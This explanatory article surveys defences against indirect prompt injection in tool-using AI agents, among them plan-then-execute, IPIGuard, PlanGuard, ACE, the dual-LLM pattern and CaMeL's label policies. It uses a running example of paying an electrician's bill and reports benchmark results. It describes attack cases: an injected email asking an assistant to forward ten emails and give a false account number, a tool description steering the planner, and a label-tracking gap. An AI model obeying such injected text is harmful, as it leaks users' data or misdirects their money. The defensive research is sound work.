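# How much of a task must be declared in advance for an AI agent's actions to be checkable

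## Agents, injected instructions and what a check compares

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which are software functions for jobs such as searching an inbox, reading a file or sending money. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, describes an agent as a model that runs "tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Since an agent's mistakes can cost money or leak private data, its operators want to check each action before it takes effect. A check compares the action with a list of steps, a set of limits, a signed permission, or at least a statement of what the task was for. The declaration is whatever people fix about a task before the agent reads any outside data. A long declaration makes checking easy but makes the agent rigid, and researchers disagree about how long it should be.

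A user might ask an agent to "pay the electrician's bill in my inbox and email her a confirmation." The user has named both actions, but the amount and the account number are in an email the user may not have opened, so the agent has to read them there.

### The loop and the text that enters it

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request, other code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The request names a tool and gives its arguments, here `send_money` with an amount and an account. A separate program, called a checker, can refuse the request before the operation runs.

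Most agents choose their calls one at a time, in a pattern that Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). At step t, the agent has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the record of every observation o and action a so far. The model picks the next action aₜ from that context, the environment returns another observation, and the cycle repeats. The model may also write "thoughts", which add reasoning to the context but change nothing outside it, and it can use them to revise its plan when something unexpected happens. With one or two worked examples in the prompt, ReAct beat agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, and by 10 on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

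For the electrician's bill, the model requests a list of messages, reads it, requests the message that looks like the bill, reads that, requests a payment with the figures it has just seen, and then requests an email. If the bill turns out to be in an attachment, the model requests the attachment. Nobody specified the number of steps or the steps themselves in advance. *VReAct* (2026), which proposes adding a verification layer to such agents, notes that one model with one prompt therefore sets the strategy, selects each action, formats it and judges whether the result is good enough, and that no component outside the loop can reject the output. Someone could add a checker at the point of execution, but under plain ReAct it would have only the user's one sentence to compare a call with.

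Suppose the inbox also holds a message from a stranger, addressed to any assistant reading the mailbox. It gives a "new" account number for the electrician and asks the assistant to forward the last ten emails to an outside address for verification. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in data that an agent reads and may obey. Security researchers call it indirect when a third party plants the instruction. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and tested it on Bing Chat. When a user had the Bing Chat sidebar open in Microsoft's Edge browser, instructions on a web page could steer the model even if they were invisible to human visitors. Greshake and colleagues likened processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code.

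SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. A parameterised query stops the attack completely because the database engine never treats the form's contents as commands. David C pointed out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that a language model has no such boundary to enforce. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the preceding text, whoever wrote it. Developers can train models to favour some text over other text, or mark the untrusted parts, but David C expects these measures to make attacks less likely but never rule them out.

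The timing of the ReAct loop makes this worse. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on agents that use websites, write the loop as a few lines of code that observe the page, ask the model for an action given the goal, the history and the observation, execute the action, and append it to the history. Because the page is observed just before the model chooses, an attacker who writes on the page can put text in front of the model immediately before each decision.

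Outside text can't be kept away from the decision altogether, because the agent needs some of it, such as the account number for paying the electrician. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent learns the file's identifier only by searching, and using it is legitimate because it fills in something the user already authorised. The same search result may also contain a request to send a copy to an attacker's address, which would enlarge what the user authorised. Since both pieces of text influence the agent, influence is a poor test for violations. The paper instead defines a violation as a call that the system executes on the real tool when the user's request, together with the legitimate steps so far, did not permit it.

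It is a clean definition, but "permitted" in it stands for what the user would accept, and no program can look that up.

A check that consults the wrong record can approve every action and still allow harm. The classic case is the confused deputy, a program that holds authority from two parties and uses one party's authority to serve the other. Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which named the problem, describes a compiler with permission to write files in its own directory. A user named the company's billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. An agent with access to a user's bank account and a stranger's email in its context is in much the same position, because the bank will confirm that the agent may send money even if the instruction came from the email.

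### Plans and policies

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of statement that people can write in advance, and gives each a simple formal structure.

They start from a single step, e = (a, I, O), where a is an action such as "read email", I is what goes into it and O is what comes out. A plan is an ordered sequence of steps, p = (e₁, e₂, …, eₙ), or more generally a directed graph of them, which leaves room for one step to feed several others. It describes one way of getting the task done. For the electrician it might look like this:

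```
e1: read_mail("bills from the electrician")    -> messages
e2: read_mail(the newest of messages)          -> bill
e3: send_money(account and amount from bill)   -> receipt
e4: send_mail(electrician, receipt)            -> sent
```

A policy describes what the agent may do, without saying what it will do. Formally it is a predicate π, a function with a yes-or-no answer, over a step and the history before it: π(e) = 1 means that the step may go ahead in the present circumstances. "Never pay anyone outside my contacts" is a policy, and so is "make at most one payment", which shows why the history matters, since the same payment is fine the first time and wrong the second. (Papers on reinforcement learning, and *ReAct* with them, use "policy" and the letter π for the agent's own way of choosing actions. The two meanings have nothing to do with each other.)

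A plan and a policy can both be described as a set of permitted plans. Let P be the set of all possible plans. Each policy π defines the subset P(π) of plans whose every step it permits. A single fixed plan is the extreme case, a policy that permits only one plan. A checker that holds such a set can mechanically add the proposed step to the steps taken so far and allow it if at least one permitted plan begins with that sequence. Xiang and colleagues want both plan and policy to change during a run, under controls, but the definitions do not depend on that.

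The principle of least privilege bears on how large the permitted set should be. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states that a program should run with the smallest set of privileges its job requires. For the electrician's bill, that would be one payment of the billed amount to her account. But nobody can write that policy with the figures in it until somebody has opened the email.

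### Counting what a declaration leaves open

The number of tool sequences a declaration permits roughly measures how much it fixes. Suppose an agent has 20 tools and the task takes 4 steps. With nothing declared, the agent can use any tool at each step, so there are 20⁴ = 160,000 possible sequences. A declaration that allows only the three tools for reading mail, sending money and sending mail leaves 3⁴ = 81. A declaration that fixes the sequence (read, read, pay, send) leaves 1.

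Some declarations fall in between. Adding "at most one payment" to the three-tool list cuts the 81 possible sequences to 48, of which 16 contain no payment and 32 contain exactly one. A plan with a single two-way branch leaves 2. For instance, the agent might pay the bill, or send the electrician a query instead if the bill looks like a duplicate.

Twenty is a realistic number of tools. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test environment for agents under attack, has 24 tools in its office workspace, 11 in its Slack workspace, 28 for travel booking and 11 for banking. If an agent can call any of the travel tools at each step, four steps allow 614,656 sequences. A tool list restricts an agent less as tasks get longer. Some *AgentDojo* tasks need as many as 18 calls, and at that length even a list of three tools allows more than 387 million sequences, while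 a fixed sequence still allows only one.

The number of possible sequences does not measure danger. One of the 81 sequences pays four times, but most of the others are merely useless. More seriously, none of these figures counts the arguments passed to each call. The one remaining sequence, read, read, pay, send, allows any amount to be paid to any account. If payments run up to 1,000 euros in steps of one cent, there are 100,000 possible payments for each account, and a checker that compares only the sequence will pass them all. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with an even shorter plan, in which an assistant reads today's calendar and emails it to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar cannot add a third call, but it can change the contents of the email.

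Piet and colleagues name the two kinds of harm. In control-flow hijacking, the attacker gets the agent to do things outside the task, such as forwarding the ten emails. In outcome manipulation, the agent still does the task, but the attacker changes the result, as with the false account number. Fixing the steps before the agent reads anything prevents control-flow hijacking, a protection security researchers call control-flow integrity, but still allows much outcome manipulation. The stranger attempted both in the message about the electrician.

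### What the user could declare about the electrician's bill

Tools and their order are only two of the things that somebody could fix beforehand.

| Declaration | For the electrician's bill | A step that a checker could then refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | Read mail, send money, send mail | Deleting a file |
| Order | Read, read, pay, send | A second payment |
| Branches | If the bill looks like a duplicate, send a query and do not pay | Paying the duplicate anyway |
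| Arguments | Pay no more than 300 euros | A payment of 3,000 euros |
| Sources of arguments | Account and amount come from the electrician's own message | A payment to the account in the stranger's message |
| Recipients | The confirmation goes to her address in the contacts | A copy to an outside address |
| Purpose | Settle this bill and tell her so | Whatever a judge finds unrelated to the bill |

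A short program can test most of these, given the right information. Checking a cap on the amount takes one comparison. Checking a rule about sources takes more, because an account number is just a string of digits by the time the payment comes up, so the system must have kept a label recording where it came from. A person or another model has to judge purpose, because no string comparison will show whether an email to the electrician's office manager serves the purpose of telling her that the money is on its way.

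The rows also differ in who could fill them in. The user's sentence supplies the purpose, two of the tools and, more or less, the order. It identifies the recipient only as "her", which still has to be matched to an address. If the address comes from the bill itself, whoever wrote the bill has chosen the recipient. To set a cap of 300 euros, the user needs some idea of what electricians charge. Nobody can fill in the exact amount and account until the email is open.

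### The two ways a check fails

A check can block a step that the task needed or allow one that does harm. Xiang and colleagues give a pair of examples in which one rule makes both errors, which suggests that the errors depend on more than how strict a rule is. The rule comes from CaMeL, a defence that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, and governs the money-transfer tool in AgentDojo. Roughly, it allows a transfer only if the user supplied the recipient and the recipient is permitted to see all the details of the transfer.

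A user then asks the agent to pay the bill from a certain email address. The payee's details come from the invoice, not the user, so the rule blocks an ordinary payment, as it would the electrician's. Another user asks the agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet he bought at a named shop. The user chose Joe as the recipient, so the payment satisfies the rule. But the agent looks up the price on the web, where an injected instruction can lead it to pay too much, and the rule doesn't limit the amount. A stricter condition on recipients would block more bills and still leave the amount unprotected. Which row of the table the declaration covers matters at least as much as how strict it is.

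The two errors also differ in how soon anyone notices them. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that access decisions should be based on permission rather than exclusion. They reasoned that a mistake in a list of permissions usually causes a refusal, which somebody soon complains about, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed in normal use. The electrician will ring if her money does not come, but the user may never notice an extra forty euros spent on the bouquet, because the task appears to have succeeded.

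Experiments measure both errors, but only indirectly. Debenedetti and colleagues' AgentDojo pairs 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. Small fixed programs inspect the state of the inbox or bank account after each run, because a model acting as judge might itself be misled by the injection. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that an agent completes, and attack success rate is the share of attack trials in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Without any added defence, the models of 2024 completed fewer than 66% of the tasks when no attack was present, and attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases. When a checker is added to such an agent, some tasks would therefore have failed without it, and so would some attacks. Measuring the checker's own errors and catches requires comparing the results with those of the same model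 running unchecked.

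## Fixing the list of steps before the agent reads anything

An agent cannot obey an injected instruction that its model never reads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their simplest design, the action-selector pattern, on that fact. Developers write a list of actions in advance, the model translates the user's request into one or more of them, and ordinary software carries them out without returning anything to the model. In their example, a shop's chatbot can fetch a link to a customer's last order, or point the customer to the settings page for passwords or payment details. An action may contain blanks, such as the order number in a prepared database query, but the model fills them in from the request alone.

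A checker then only has to confirm that the chosen action is on the list, but developers must foresee every request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues try the pattern on an assistant that finds and sorts files. They conclude that most of the work shifts to writing the commands, and that the assistant mostly loses the model's ability to do loose searches, such as for "tax-related" documents. An action selector could pay the electrician only if a programmer had already written a command for paying the latest bill from a given sender, including the code that finds the amount in the email. If the electrician changed the layout of her bills, that code might fail, and the model could not help because it never sees the bills.

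### Committing to the calls first

Plan-then-execute systems use tool results, but only after the plan is fixed. The system gives a planner, usually a large model, the user's request and a description of the tools. Before the system opens any email, the planner writes the full list of tool calls, with the arguments already available and blanks for the rest. An executor then makes the calls in order. Results can fill the blanks in later calls, but they cannot add, remove or reorder calls.

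For the electrician's bill, the planner could write the same four calls as before. The executor's inbox search also finds the stranger's message asking for the last ten emails. The message may mislead a model that fills in the blanks, but the plan has no step that collects ten emails, and the executor cannot add one. The plan includes one outgoing email, however, so it matters whether the planner took the recipient's address from the user's contacts or left it blank.

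The amount and the account still have to come from the inbox. If the agent mistakes the stranger's message for her newest bill, it pays the stranger, and all four calls still match the plan.

How much the executor can get wrong depends on its design. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, describe executors ranging from a simple loop to a complete ReAct agent working on one step of the plan. Because a complete agent brings back the freedom that the plan removed, they recommend giving the executor only the tools for the current step. If step one is to calculate a total and step two is to email it, the executor should have only the calculator during step one, so that an injection arriving then cannot make it send email.

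Even a short list of tools can be dangerous if their arguments are not fixed in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that commits to two standard commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. An injection could still make it find private files and move them to a public network drive.

They recommend plan-then-execute for three of the ten applications they study: the file assistant, a database agent, and an email and calendar assistant. They think the email and calendar assistant's choice and order of actions should very rarely depend on what a message says. Even so, a request like "notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation" needs a plan that allows for an unknown number of emails to people the planner cannot yet name. The database agent loses more, because it can no longer check query results and decide whether they answer the user's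 question.

From such cases, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer meaningful and reliable safety guarantees while they and their defences rely on the current class of language models. They expected better models and better attack detectors to help, but not to rule attacks out. They advised building agents for particular applications and combining several patterns. Agents have become much more capable since then, but this does not refute the argument, which is about what anyone can guarantee.

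### Control-flow integrity

The guarantee of plan-then-execute has an older counterpart in ordinary software. In a buffer-overflow attack, someone sends a program more data than it has room for, and the excess overwrites the memory that determines which instruction runs next. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) proposed a defence that works out a graph of every legitimate jump in the program beforehand. In the basic version, each permitted destination carries a label, and the program checks for the right label before any jump whose target depends on data. The paper showed that even an attacker who can rewrite all of the program's data memory cannot make the program execute any instruction outside the graph.

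The attacker can still do harm inside the graph. Abadi and colleagues mention programs that misread a string of arguments and launch the wrong program through a jump the graph allows. Chen, Xu and Sezer (2005), in *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats*, warned the same year that once defences protected control flow, attackers would have reason to target other data instead.

For an agent, the tool calls and their order correspond to the graph, and the account number is data. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a planning defence for agents that remember earlier requests, points out that an attack on the data needs no malicious instruction. A filter that searches emails for commands would find none in a forged bill, because the only thing wrong with the bill is the account number. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) therefore makes data flow a separate requirement.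 The system must mark sensitive values when it reads them and block calls that would send them to unauthorised destinations.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) formalises this kind of guarantee by comparing the running agent with an imaginary reference agent that executes the plan unchanged. In one of its examples, the plan contains a single payment command, so the reference agent pays at most once. After an injection, the real agent pays twice, first the attacker and then the bill, so counting payments exposes the attack. If the attacker had instead changed the account number on the bill, both agents would have paid once, and counting payments would not have detected the change.

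### Planning without seeing the installed tools

A planner relies on written descriptions to know which tools exist. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit this in IsolateGPT, an earlier system that runs each app in its own sealed environment. In the example, a user with two fare-calculating apps, MetroHail and QuickRide, asks for a taxi fare. QuickRide's description contains an instruction to leave MetroHail out of the plan, and the planner follows it, so the attack succeeds before the agent calls any tool.

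Their own system, Abstract-Concrete-Execute, hides the installed apps from the abstract planner, which receives only the user's request and, if necessary, a trusted note about the setting. The planner invents tools for the task, giving each a name, a description, and input and output types. It then writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that calls these tools. For the electrician, it might invent a bill finder, a payment tool and an email sender.

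In the concrete phase, another model call decides which installed apps could stand in for the invented ones. It judges each pair separately, so QuickRide's description doesn't affect whether MetroHail qualifies. Then a program checks the whole plan against rules about which kinds of data may reach which apps. For example, it rejects a plan that loads bank details and passes them to an email app cleared only for personal data. It can do this before the first step runs because the entire plan already exists.

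Li and colleagues tested the system on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks that arrive through tool results, and no attacker's app ran. The system used the right app in about 60% of cases with Qwen-2.5-72B or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 85.3% with a combination of GPT-4o and o3-mini. With Claude, much of the loss came from planning blind with invented tools, which the system matched to the expected app only 66.6% of the time. Results were better on a second benchmark, which also checks the final answers. With GPT-4.1, the system got 95%, 80% and 85.7% right on that benchmark's three sets of tasks, and took between 12 and 21 seconds per request.

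On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, an attacker's app ran in 3 of 2,000 trials. Li and colleagues did not count these as violations because each time the app's description suited the user's request. That is fair by their definition, but it means the abstract plan specifies that a market-analysis tool will run without specifying whose. Type checks leave a similar gap. In the taxi example, QuickRide returned a sentence telling the assistant to report a false fare for its competitor, MetroHail. The plan expected a number, so the user saw MetroHail's real fare and an error for QuickRide, but a wrong number from QuickRide would have passed the check.

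### Leaving arguments and further reading open

*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the planner see the tools. The planner draws a graph in which each node is a tool call and each arrow means that one call needs another's result. It marks any argument it cannot know yet as unknown. The executor runs each call after the calls it depends on, and a model fills in the unknown arguments from the earlier results.

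A graph like this can lack a step that the task needs, for instance if the electrician's email contains only a note that the bill is attached. An and colleagues therefore allow the executor to add calls that read something, but never calls that change anything. This means an agent asked to read a to-do list and pay whatever bills are on it can't make the payments, because they are not in the graph. An and colleagues think users should avoid such requests, since anyone who can write on the list could order a payment.

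The system also addresses attacks that need only a tool already in the plan, such as an injected transfer when the user has asked for a payment. If the model finds an instruction in the retrieved text while filling in an argument, it is prompted to write that instruction as a separate new call. The system never runs this call but returns a fake success message, and the model goes back to the user's own payment as if the instruction had been carried out.

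An and colleagues switched these two additions on and off, using GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo and the strongest of their four attacks. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Version | User tasks completed without an attack, of 97 | Attacks that succeeded, of 629 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 66 | 171 |
| Graph alone | 51 | 20 |
| Graph with extra reading | 63 | 30 |
| Graph with fake calls | 50 | 2 |
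| Graph with both | 67 | 4 |

The graph alone stopped most of the attacks, but the agent finished 15 fewer tasks. Permission to read more recovered 12 of them, so much of the loss from a fixed plan in this test came from not being able to look things up. The last row's advantage over no defence is probably noise, since the full system finished 65 tasks in the main experiment. The full system roughly doubled both the running time and the amount of text the model processed.

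Extra reading also let through ten more attacks. An and colleagues attribute the increase to harmless acts that AgentDojo counts as successful attacks, such as visiting a website the attacker named. But such visits aren't always harmless, because a request for a page can carry private information in its address. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list web requests among the ways to smuggle data out.

The fake calls are weaker protection than the graph. They work only if the model recognises the instruction and ignores it, and An and colleagues report that this fails in rare cases. They also don't help against a forged bill that contains no instruction.

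### Comparing a free-running agent with a plan

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) lets the agent choose its own calls rather than follow a plan, and compares each call with a reference set produced by a separate planner. The planner is given only the user's request and the tool definitions. If the agent's call is identical to one in the set, it goes ahead. If it uses a tool that isn't in the set, PlanGuard blocks it. If the tool matches but the arguments differ, a second model judges whether the difference is harmless.

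Gong and Deng tested this on InjecAgent with DeepSeek-V3.2, after telling the agent to obey any command in a tool's output. Attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time without the defence and never with it. Exact comparison alone also stopped every attack, but it raised false alarms in 27% of harmless cases in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other. Adding the second model cut those rates to 0.97% and 3.28%. Many of the false alarms had come from trivial differences, such as one model writing "last_week" where another wrote "lastweek", which is a good reason not to compare arguments as strings.

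A reference set is also less strict than a list. It doesn't specify the order of actions or how many times each may occur, so an agent that repeats an approved payment passes the comparison again.

The call to pay the electrician would always go to the second model, because the planner cannot supply her account number. That model receives the user's request, the reference set, the proposed call and the agent's stated reasoning, but not the bill. Gong and Deng acknowledge the problem with almost the same example, "Pay the bill in the email", where the planner can confirm that a payment is appropriate but has nothing to check the details against. They argue that an attacker would struggle to hide a message to the second model inside a date or an amount, because tools reject arguments in the wrong format. But the agent's reasoning has no required format, and the agent writes it after reading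 the attacker's text, so it could carry such a message.

The perfect scores on InjecAgent call for some caution for the same reason. The benchmark uses 17 tools for the users' tasks and 62 for the attackers' goals, so a typical attack calls for a tool that the task does not need. Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the attacker's app ran. Their result and Gong and Deng's are good evidence that planning first blocks tools outside the task, but they tell us very little about whether it stops false account numbers.

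### When the plan itself is wrong

All of these checks compare the executor, or the running agent, with the planner. If the planner makes a mistake, the executor can repeat it and pass. Gong and Deng call it "mathematically impossible" for injected text to influence their reference set. That is true of text the agent retrieves later, but a planner that has read nothing hostile can still misunderstand the request. It might take "her" to mean the wrong person, or assume the newest message is the bill when it is an appointment reminder.

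Hostile text can reach the planner too. IPIGuard and PlanGuard both treat tool descriptions as trustworthy, which makes them vulnerable to QuickRide's trick, and *SPA* lists tool names and descriptions as a separate attack surface. The user may also unknowingly paste hostile text from a website into the request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state that plan-then-execute does not protect against injections in the user's prompt.

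A rigid plan can even encourage the planner to include more tools than the task needs. The prompt for IPIGuard's planner includes a warning that no new tools will be available later and an instruction to include every tool that might provide relevant information. This is sensible when the planner has only one chance to choose tools, but it works against the principle of least privilege.

Del Rosario and colleagues suggest a verifier that inspects the plan before the executor starts. The verifier can be a set of rules, another model or a person. If it is a model, they recommend giving it a different prompt or different training from the planner's, so that it is less likely to make the same mistake. A person has the advantage of knowing what the request meant.

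*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how well people do this. In a simulated environment, 248 participants worked with plan-then-execute agents on six everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying by credit card. The study varied how far participants could intervene in the plan and in its execution. Participants repaired some flawed plans and some errors in execution, which improved the results, but on certain tasks their changes made the plan worse. Taking part also demanded considerable mental effort and lowered people's confidence in their decisions. It did not teach them when to trust the agent, and He and colleagues think this may be because a wrong plan can look plausible. The flaws in that study were ordinary mistakes, whereas an attacker who influenced the planner would have a strong reason to make the plan look plausible.

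Reading one plan is at least less tiring than approving every call, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn leads overloaded users to approve unsafe actions. A user who read the plan for the electrician's bill might well notice a second payment or an email to a stranger. But the payment line shows only that the account and amount will come from the bill. This is true even if the bill has a false account number, so to catch one, the user has to see the payment after the executor has filled it in.

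## Separating instructions from data: the dual-LLM design and CaMeL

Some model has to read the electrician's email, because the account number appears only there. In IPIGuard, the model that reads the email also writes the arguments of the next call and may propose further calls. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, had already proposed a stricter separation, in which the email is read by a model that cannot act, while the model that makes every decision never reads it.

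### Two models and a controller

The planner, which Willison calls the privileged LLM, receives the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model has no tools and works on text that an attacker may have written. Willison expects that it could "go rogue at any moment". An ordinary program called the controller sits between the two models. It stores all outside text and all of the quarantined model's output under names such as `$VAR1`, and passes only those names to the planner.

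The electrician's bill would go like this:

| Planner's request | What the controller does | What the planner gets back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch the electrician's bill | Fetches the message and stores its text | The name `$VAR1` |
| Ask the quarantined model for the account number and amount in `$VAR1` | Runs the quarantined model on the text and stores its two answers | The names `$VAR2` and `$VAR3` |
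| Send `$VAR3` to account `$VAR2` | Puts in the real figures and makes the payment | Confirmation of the payment |
| Tell the electrician that `$VAR3` is on its way | Puts in the amount and sends the email | Confirmation of the email |

The planner can still choose its calls one at a time, and Willison suggests a ReAct loop for this. But the names carry no information, so nothing in the email can affect which call comes next. He allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed set of categories, such as "bill" or "reminder". The controller can then confirm that the answer is one of them and show it to the planner.

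The stranger's request to forward ten emails reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot forward anything. The false account number is harder to stop. If the quarantined model returns the stranger's number instead of the electrician's, the controller stores it as `$VAR2`, and the planner pays the stranger without seeing the number.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, acknowledged that he had missed this flaw until the CaMeL paper described it. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. Someone who can edit the notes can replace Bob's address with their own and receive the document, even though the assistant carries out exactly the steps it planned.

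Willison had other doubts from the start and called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that lets outside text reach the planner would undo the protection. The controller also displays text to the user, so an injection can target the user instead, for example by asking them to paste encoded private data into a website.

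### A request written as a program

CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. The planner first turns the user's request into a program, written in a restricted form of Python that leaves out features such as open-ended loops. CaMeL's developers chose Python because language models already write it well. A program for the electrician's bill might be:

```python
messages = search_mail("electrician bill")
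details = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the account number and the amount due", messages, Payment)
send_money(details.account, details.amount)
address = find_contact("electrician").email
note = "I have paid your bill of " + details.amount
send_mail(address, note)
```

The program calls the quarantined model like any other function. `Payment` specifies the form of the answer, here an account number and an amount. A custom interpreter runs the program line by line and makes all the tool calls itself. An injection can change the contents of `details`, but it cannot add a line to the program.

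This arrangement also helps privacy. The planner must be a capable model and will often run on a company's servers, but it never receives the emails. Willison points out that a smaller quarantined model could read them on the user's own computer.

Writing the program first also requires the planner to know what each tool's output will look like. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add a full description of the output format to every tool before CaMeL agents performed reasonably well in their tests. CaMeL's developers had done the same. An ordinary agent can look at the output and work out its structure.

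### Tracing the labels

CaMeL attaches a label to every value. The label has two parts, which Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe as the value's sources and its permitted readers. When the program makes a new value out of old ones, the new value needs a label too. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the usual rule for combining labels. If z is made from x and y, then

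sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Anyone who could have written either part could have influenced the result, and only people who may read both parts may read the result.

Suppose the mail search returns both the electrician's bill and the stranger's message, and that the permitted readers of an email are its sender and its recipient. The labels are then:

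| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The electrician's message | Electrician | User, electrician |
| The stranger's message | Stranger | User, stranger |
| `messages` and `details` | Electrician, stranger | User |
| `address` | User's contacts | User, electrician |
| `note` | User, electrician, stranger | User |

The interpreter uses these labels to apply policies. In CaMeL, a policy is a short Python function that runs just before a tool call. It receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason. If the policy denies the call, the system can ask the user to approve it.

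Setting the payment aside, suppose the email policy requires that the recipient's address come from a trusted source and that the recipient be allowed to read everything in the message. The electrician's address meets the first condition because it comes from the user's contacts. The note fails the second because the quarantined model read both messages to find the amount, so the amount's label allows only the user to read it. The interpreter therefore blocks the note, even though the amount is for the electrician's own bill.

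CaMeL would have allowed the step if the program had searched only for messages from the electrician's address, which would have kept her among the permitted readers, or if it had left the amount out of the note. Either version would still have done the task correctly, so whether CaMeL blocks a harmless step can depend on how the planner happens to write the code.

### The money-transfer rule

The payment falls under the stricter money-transfer rule that Xiang and colleagues criticise, which accepts a payee only if the user supplied it. The label on `details` lists the electrician and the stranger as sources, so the interpreter blocks the payment. It would block the payment even if the stranger had never written, because the details would still have come from the electrician and not the user.

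The same rule fails to stop an inflated payment to Joe for the bouquet because it checks sources only for the payee. The label on the amount correctly lists a web page as its source, but the rule checks only that Joe may read the amount, and anyone may read a public web page.

Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule for the same tool that covers the amount as well:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

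AG means "at every point on every path through the program", and a tainted value is one derived from untrusted data. This rule would stop the inflated payment for the bouquet. It would also block more bill payments, including one where the user types in the electrician's account number and only the amount comes from her email.

A better rule for this task would accept an account number and an amount from a message sent by the electrician, up to a limit the user sets. Labels could support such a rule if the mail system verified senders' addresses, as Costa and colleagues note mail servers can do. The rule would still fail if someone had broken into the electrician's email account. Someone would also have to write the rule, even though it would be useful for little besides paying this electrician.

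CaMeL's developers acknowledge the work of writing and maintaining policies as a limitation. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble with such policies himself and is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to think about them. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, expect that in large companies hundreds of tools would each need a policy, and that the policies would end up duplicated or inconsistent.

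Tallam and Miller propose sorting actions by their consequences instead. Reading non-sensitive data would need only a basic check. Changing the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if any argument came from an untrusted source. An irreversible action, such as a bank transfer, would need full checks and multi-factor approval. The electrician would be paid, but only after the user approved the transfer.

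### Checking the whole program in advance

A CaMeL policy checks one tool call at a time, only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, also checks the whole program before any tool runs. It turns the program into a finite-state machine, in which each state is a point in the program and each transition is a possible next step. It then labels the states with facts such as which tool the program calls there and whether the arguments are tainted. A model checker tests every path through the machine against the rules.

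This makes it possible to require that something happens, as well as to forbid things. The user might want every payment to be followed by an email:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ AF call_send_mail)

AF means "eventually, on every path". A policy that runs at each call cannot express this rule naturally, because if the program never sends the email, there is no call to check.

An early check also saves work. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a security team whose agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If the agent's program lacks the approval step, CaMeL detects this only when the program tries to disconnect the computer, perhaps after a long analysis. CaMeLoT rejects the program at the start and gives the planner an example of a path that breaks the rule, so it can try again.

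The electrician's program would fail the stricter money rule in this way before the agent had opened any email. The planner could not fix it by rearranging the lines, because the account number is only in the email. CaMeLoT may also reject some safe programs, because it doesn't work out how many times a loop will run and so checks paths that could never occur.

### How CaMeL performs

The CaMeL paper says the system "effectively solves" AgentDojo, meaning that it stops the benchmark's attacks, but does not claim to have solved prompt injection. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completes 67% of AgentDojo tasks. That figure needs some caution because the reference they give for it points to a different paper.

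CaMeL's policies seem to account for much of the drop in the tasks it completes, at least where money is involved. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on the policy checks halves the share of tasks CaMeL completes in AgentDojo's banking suite. The suite has only 16 tasks, and many of them ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The rule that a payee must come from the user probably explains much of the loss.

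Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's label tracking. One of them is an old problem in computer security, which a short program can illustrate:

```python
small = True
rich = True
if balance > 10000:
    small = False
if small:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_mail("stranger@example.com", "hello")
```

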